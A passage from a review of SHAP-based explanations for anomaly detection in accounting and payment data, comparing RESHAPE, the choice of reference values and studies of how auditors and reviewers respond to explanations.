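A background set with equal numbers of all three gives 0.43 to each attribute. The tie is reasonable because the clerk could have picked the wrong document type or the wrong account.

Müller and colleagues do not say whether a SHAP run replaces all the columns of an attribute together. Replacing them one at a time would create entries that no ledger contains, such as one posted to both purchases and wages, or to no account. Replacing them together avoids this and leaves far fewer subsets to evaluate.

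### How RESHAPE compared with earlier methods

Müller and colleagues compared RESHAPE with SHAP applied to the total error and with Antwarg and colleagues' method, which explains single columns. One dataset contained 533,091 synthetic accounting entries, whose nine attributes became 704 columns. Another contained 238,894 payments by the city of Philadelphia, whose 11 attributes became 8,565 columns. In both, they planted anomalies by giving one attribute a value that occurred nowhere else. A third dataset had 20 yes-or-no attributes, five of which were computed from others by rules such as AND. Its anomalies broke these rules.

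The measures reflect what an auditor would want from an explanation. They include how high the relevant attribute ranks, how high a meaningless attribute ranks, and how quickly the anomaly score falls as one corrects the top-ranked attributes. Müller and colleagues also checked whether repeated runs rank the attributes in the same order, because supervisors expect auditors' analyses to be reproducible.

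| Measure | Random order | SHAP on total error | SHAP on single columns | RESHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND rule: reciprocal rank of the first of its three attributes | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AND rule: reciprocal rank of the computed attribute | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Accounting: area under the Hits@n curve | 4.11 | 5.25 | 2.94 | 6.61 |
| Payments: area under the Hits@n curve | 5.15 | 6.21 | 3.41 | 7.37 |
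| Accounting: reciprocal rank of a meaningless attribute (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Payments: reciprocal rank of a meaningless attribute (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

For the AND rule, the column method ranked the two inputs first, while RESHAPE more often ranked the computed result first. Neither ranking is clearly better, because a broken rule does not show which of its three values is wrong.

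On the accounting and payment data, the column method did worse than a random order. It explains how the other attributes led to a reconstructed value, but a random new value has no connection to those attributes, so the explanation rarely identifies it. RESHAPE did best, with areas that correspond to an average position of roughly third or fourth among nine attributes and fourth or fifth among eleven. Each result comes from only 20 anomalies, and on the payment data RESHAPE's lead of 1.16 over SHAP on the total error is small compared with a standard deviation of 2.92. RESHAPE and SHAP on the total error lowered the anomaly score at a similar pace, and RESHAPE's top-ranked attribute varied least between runs.

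An auditor could find these anomalies immediately without SHAP by counting how often each value has occurred before, since the anomalous values occur nowhere else. Müller and colleagues also did not test the ranking by summed attribute errors on its own, although it is the first step of their method. A comparison on rare combinations, which Schreyer and colleagues associate with fraud, would better test whether the Shapley values add anything.

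### Reference values and the fields that experts marked

Tritscher and colleagues had a better standard for fraud, because auditing experts marked the fields that indicated each one. Their data come from a business game in which players ran a production company in real company software and several fraud schemes took place. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal records and explained its total score for 86 frauds with Kernel SHAP, changing only the reference values. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating marked from unmarked features, on a scale of 0 to 100.

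| Reference values | Mean agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest normal record | 56.0 | 15.1 |
| Average of the training data | 74.4 | 17.1 |
| Zero | 82.1 | 14.2 |
| Values that minimize the score | 88.6 | 11.2 |

Random numbers multiplied by the record's own values scored 52.3. SHAP did barely better than this random baseline when it used the nearest normal record as the reference, although Tritscher and colleagues used the same detector and frauds throughout.

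The ledger example suggests why. A feature gets an attribution of zero if the record and the reference have the same value. The nearest normal record resembles the fraud in most fields, possibly including one that the experts marked. For the payment posted to wages, the entries "payroll, wages" and "payment, bank" are equally near, and the choice of reference determines which attribute is assigned the whole error. In Takeishi and Kawahara's tests, by contrast, neighbours usually improved Kernel SHAP, but those tests used eight neighbours and shifted a single feature.

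For yes-or-no columns, a baseline of zero ensures that only values the entry has can rank high, because columns that are already zero cannot receive any attribution. With average baselines, an account that the entry does not use can also receive an attribution, because its column changes from 0 to a fraction.

Takeishi and Kawahara's minimizing rule did best on the fraud data, but on photographs of wire mesh it scored 57.7, the lowest of the four. The search had found invisibly small pixel changes that made a bent wire look normal to the detector. A later paper from the group, described in the University of Würzburg's *Our Paper "Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation" was accepted*, uses generative diffusion models to adapt Shapley-based explanations to anomaly detection.

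*explainable ERP fraud detection*, the code repository for a 2022 study of fraud detectors on the same data, reports that high detection performance did not necessarily come with high explanation quality. Tritscher and colleagues used the autoencoder, the second-best detector, because the decisions of the best one, a one-class support vector machine, were erratic. Few datasets allow such comparisons, since experts have to mark the fraudulent fields by hand. The University of Würzburg's *our paper data generation for explainable occupational fraud detection was accepted* presents a simulation that avoids this by producing company data in which the fraudulent fields are known from the start.

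### What auditors say about explanations

Gnoss and colleagues asked nine auditors about explanations of an autoencoder that had flagged entries in a food company's domestic revenue account. They explained substitute models rather than the autoencoder itself, as De Bonis and colleagues did in their work on galaxies. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network to predict which of the 6,643 entries the autoencoder would flag, and used SHAP only for the neural network. They gave each attribute the rank of its highest column, which favours attributes with many possible values because they have more columns.

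The three substitutes each ranked a different attribute first. The posting key ranked near the top for logistic regression and SHAP, but the decision tree did not use it. In the logistic regression, one posting key and the debit indicator had the same odds ratio, 12.33. The two columns therefore probably always coincide in these data, and the tree needed only one of them. An auditor who saw only the tree would conclude that the posting key was irrelevant.

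The auditors considered machine learning useful and explanations necessary, and said the rankings gave them new insights. But when asked whether the rankings matched their experience, their average answer was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They ranked technical attributes such as the posting key much lower than the models did, and explained that people find it hard to see patterns in them. They were also surprised that some very frequent values came out as suspicious. They did not judge any entries with and without an explanation.

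*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) reports a more favourable response. It applies SHAP to an isolation forest, which scores a transaction by how few random splits separate it from the rest. The experts who evaluated the system said the explanations made them more confident in their decisions and improved the quality of their documentation. Better documentation is useful in itself to auditors, who must record how they reached a conclusion, but greater confidence helps only if the decisions are right. Like the warranty experts and the plant operators, these experts gave opinions, which do not show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

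### What reviewers decide

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) measured decisions directly in two experiments with 159 participants. In the first, 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course judged whether a classifier had correctly predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about the person and the classifier's confidence score. They judged ten cases without SHAP values, then the same ten with them. Accuracy was 59 percent without SHAP values and 61 percent with them, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. The order should have favoured SHAP, because participants had already considered each case once. In a separate round with different cases, they rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale at 4.74 without SHAP values and 4.81 with them.

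The second experiment used 13 facts about school pupils and predictions of their mathematics results. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and doctoral students, saw one set of cases with SHAP values and another without. Again, accuracy and effort did not differ significantly, but the estimate for accuracy was much less precise and was compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them. The data on time did not fit the statistical model, so Weerts and colleagues drew no conclusion about speed.

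SHAP did change what people paid attention to. In one case, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the pupil's absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. In the first experiment, participants wrote afterwards that they had relied mainly on the facts about the person and on the confidence score.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 37 reviewers, five of them professional fraud analysts. They made 3,735 decisions on five datasets, including real card payments. Each reviewer saw a classifier's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewers chose "risk" or "no risk", then stated how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. The researchers compared eight choices of reference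 values with a version that had no explanation.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than the average over all explanations.

| Reference values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
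| Values from real records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar records | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Records with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, although modest effects remain possible. For values drawn separately, the reported error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. None of the explanations shortened the median decision time, and those that used zero as the reference lengthened it by about 16 percent. But three kinds of explanation raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half.

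Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Their evidence is indirect, because higher confidence without higher accuracy does not prove that explanations led reviewers to accept more wrong scores. Reviewers' accuracy did fall steeply when the classifier's score was far from the truth. They may have relied on the wrong scores, but these cases may also be harder for people to judge.

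Reviewers' clarity ratings also did not follow the quality measures used in earlier studies. Explanations with zero references agreed well with the fields experts had marked in Tritscher and colleagues' data, but reviewers in this study found them the least clear. These findings can both hold because the tasks differ. Explanations that did better on replacement tests, or that concentrated on fewer features, were not rated clearer and did not make reviewers more confident. Faithfulness tests are therefore a poor way to predict how reviewers will respond to an explanation.

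### From classifiers to reconstruction errors

Both experiments used classifiers, so their results apply only partly to autoencoders. A classifier's score already estimates the answer the reviewer has to give, so an explanation may add little. A reconstruction error only measures how unusual an entry is, and the auditor still has to decide whether the entry is wrong. An explanation that identifies the account as the unusual attribute, for example, could save time when entries have many attributes, whereas participants in the first experiment could take in all five facts at a glance.

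Explanations of reconstruction errors can also do more harm, because smearing can put a normal field at the top of the list. Weerts and colleagues' participants gave more weight to features with large SHAP values, so an auditor might spend time checking the wrong field. But auditors, unlike the participants, can open the invoice or ask the person who posted the entry, so a wrong suggestion need not lead to a wrong decision.

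*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) argues that some decisions depend on information that no list of features contains. Its example is SHAP explanations of a classifier for cryptocurrency transfers. A large amount gets a high SHAP value whether the transfer belongs to a wealthy customer, a thief or a money launderer. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to see the pattern of surrounding transfers, such as one account sending money to many others. The same problem affects an autoencoder that processes one ledger entry at a time. If an employee splits a large payment into several ordinary ones to stay below an approval limit, each entry can look normal, and the auditor has to compare them to notice the fraud.
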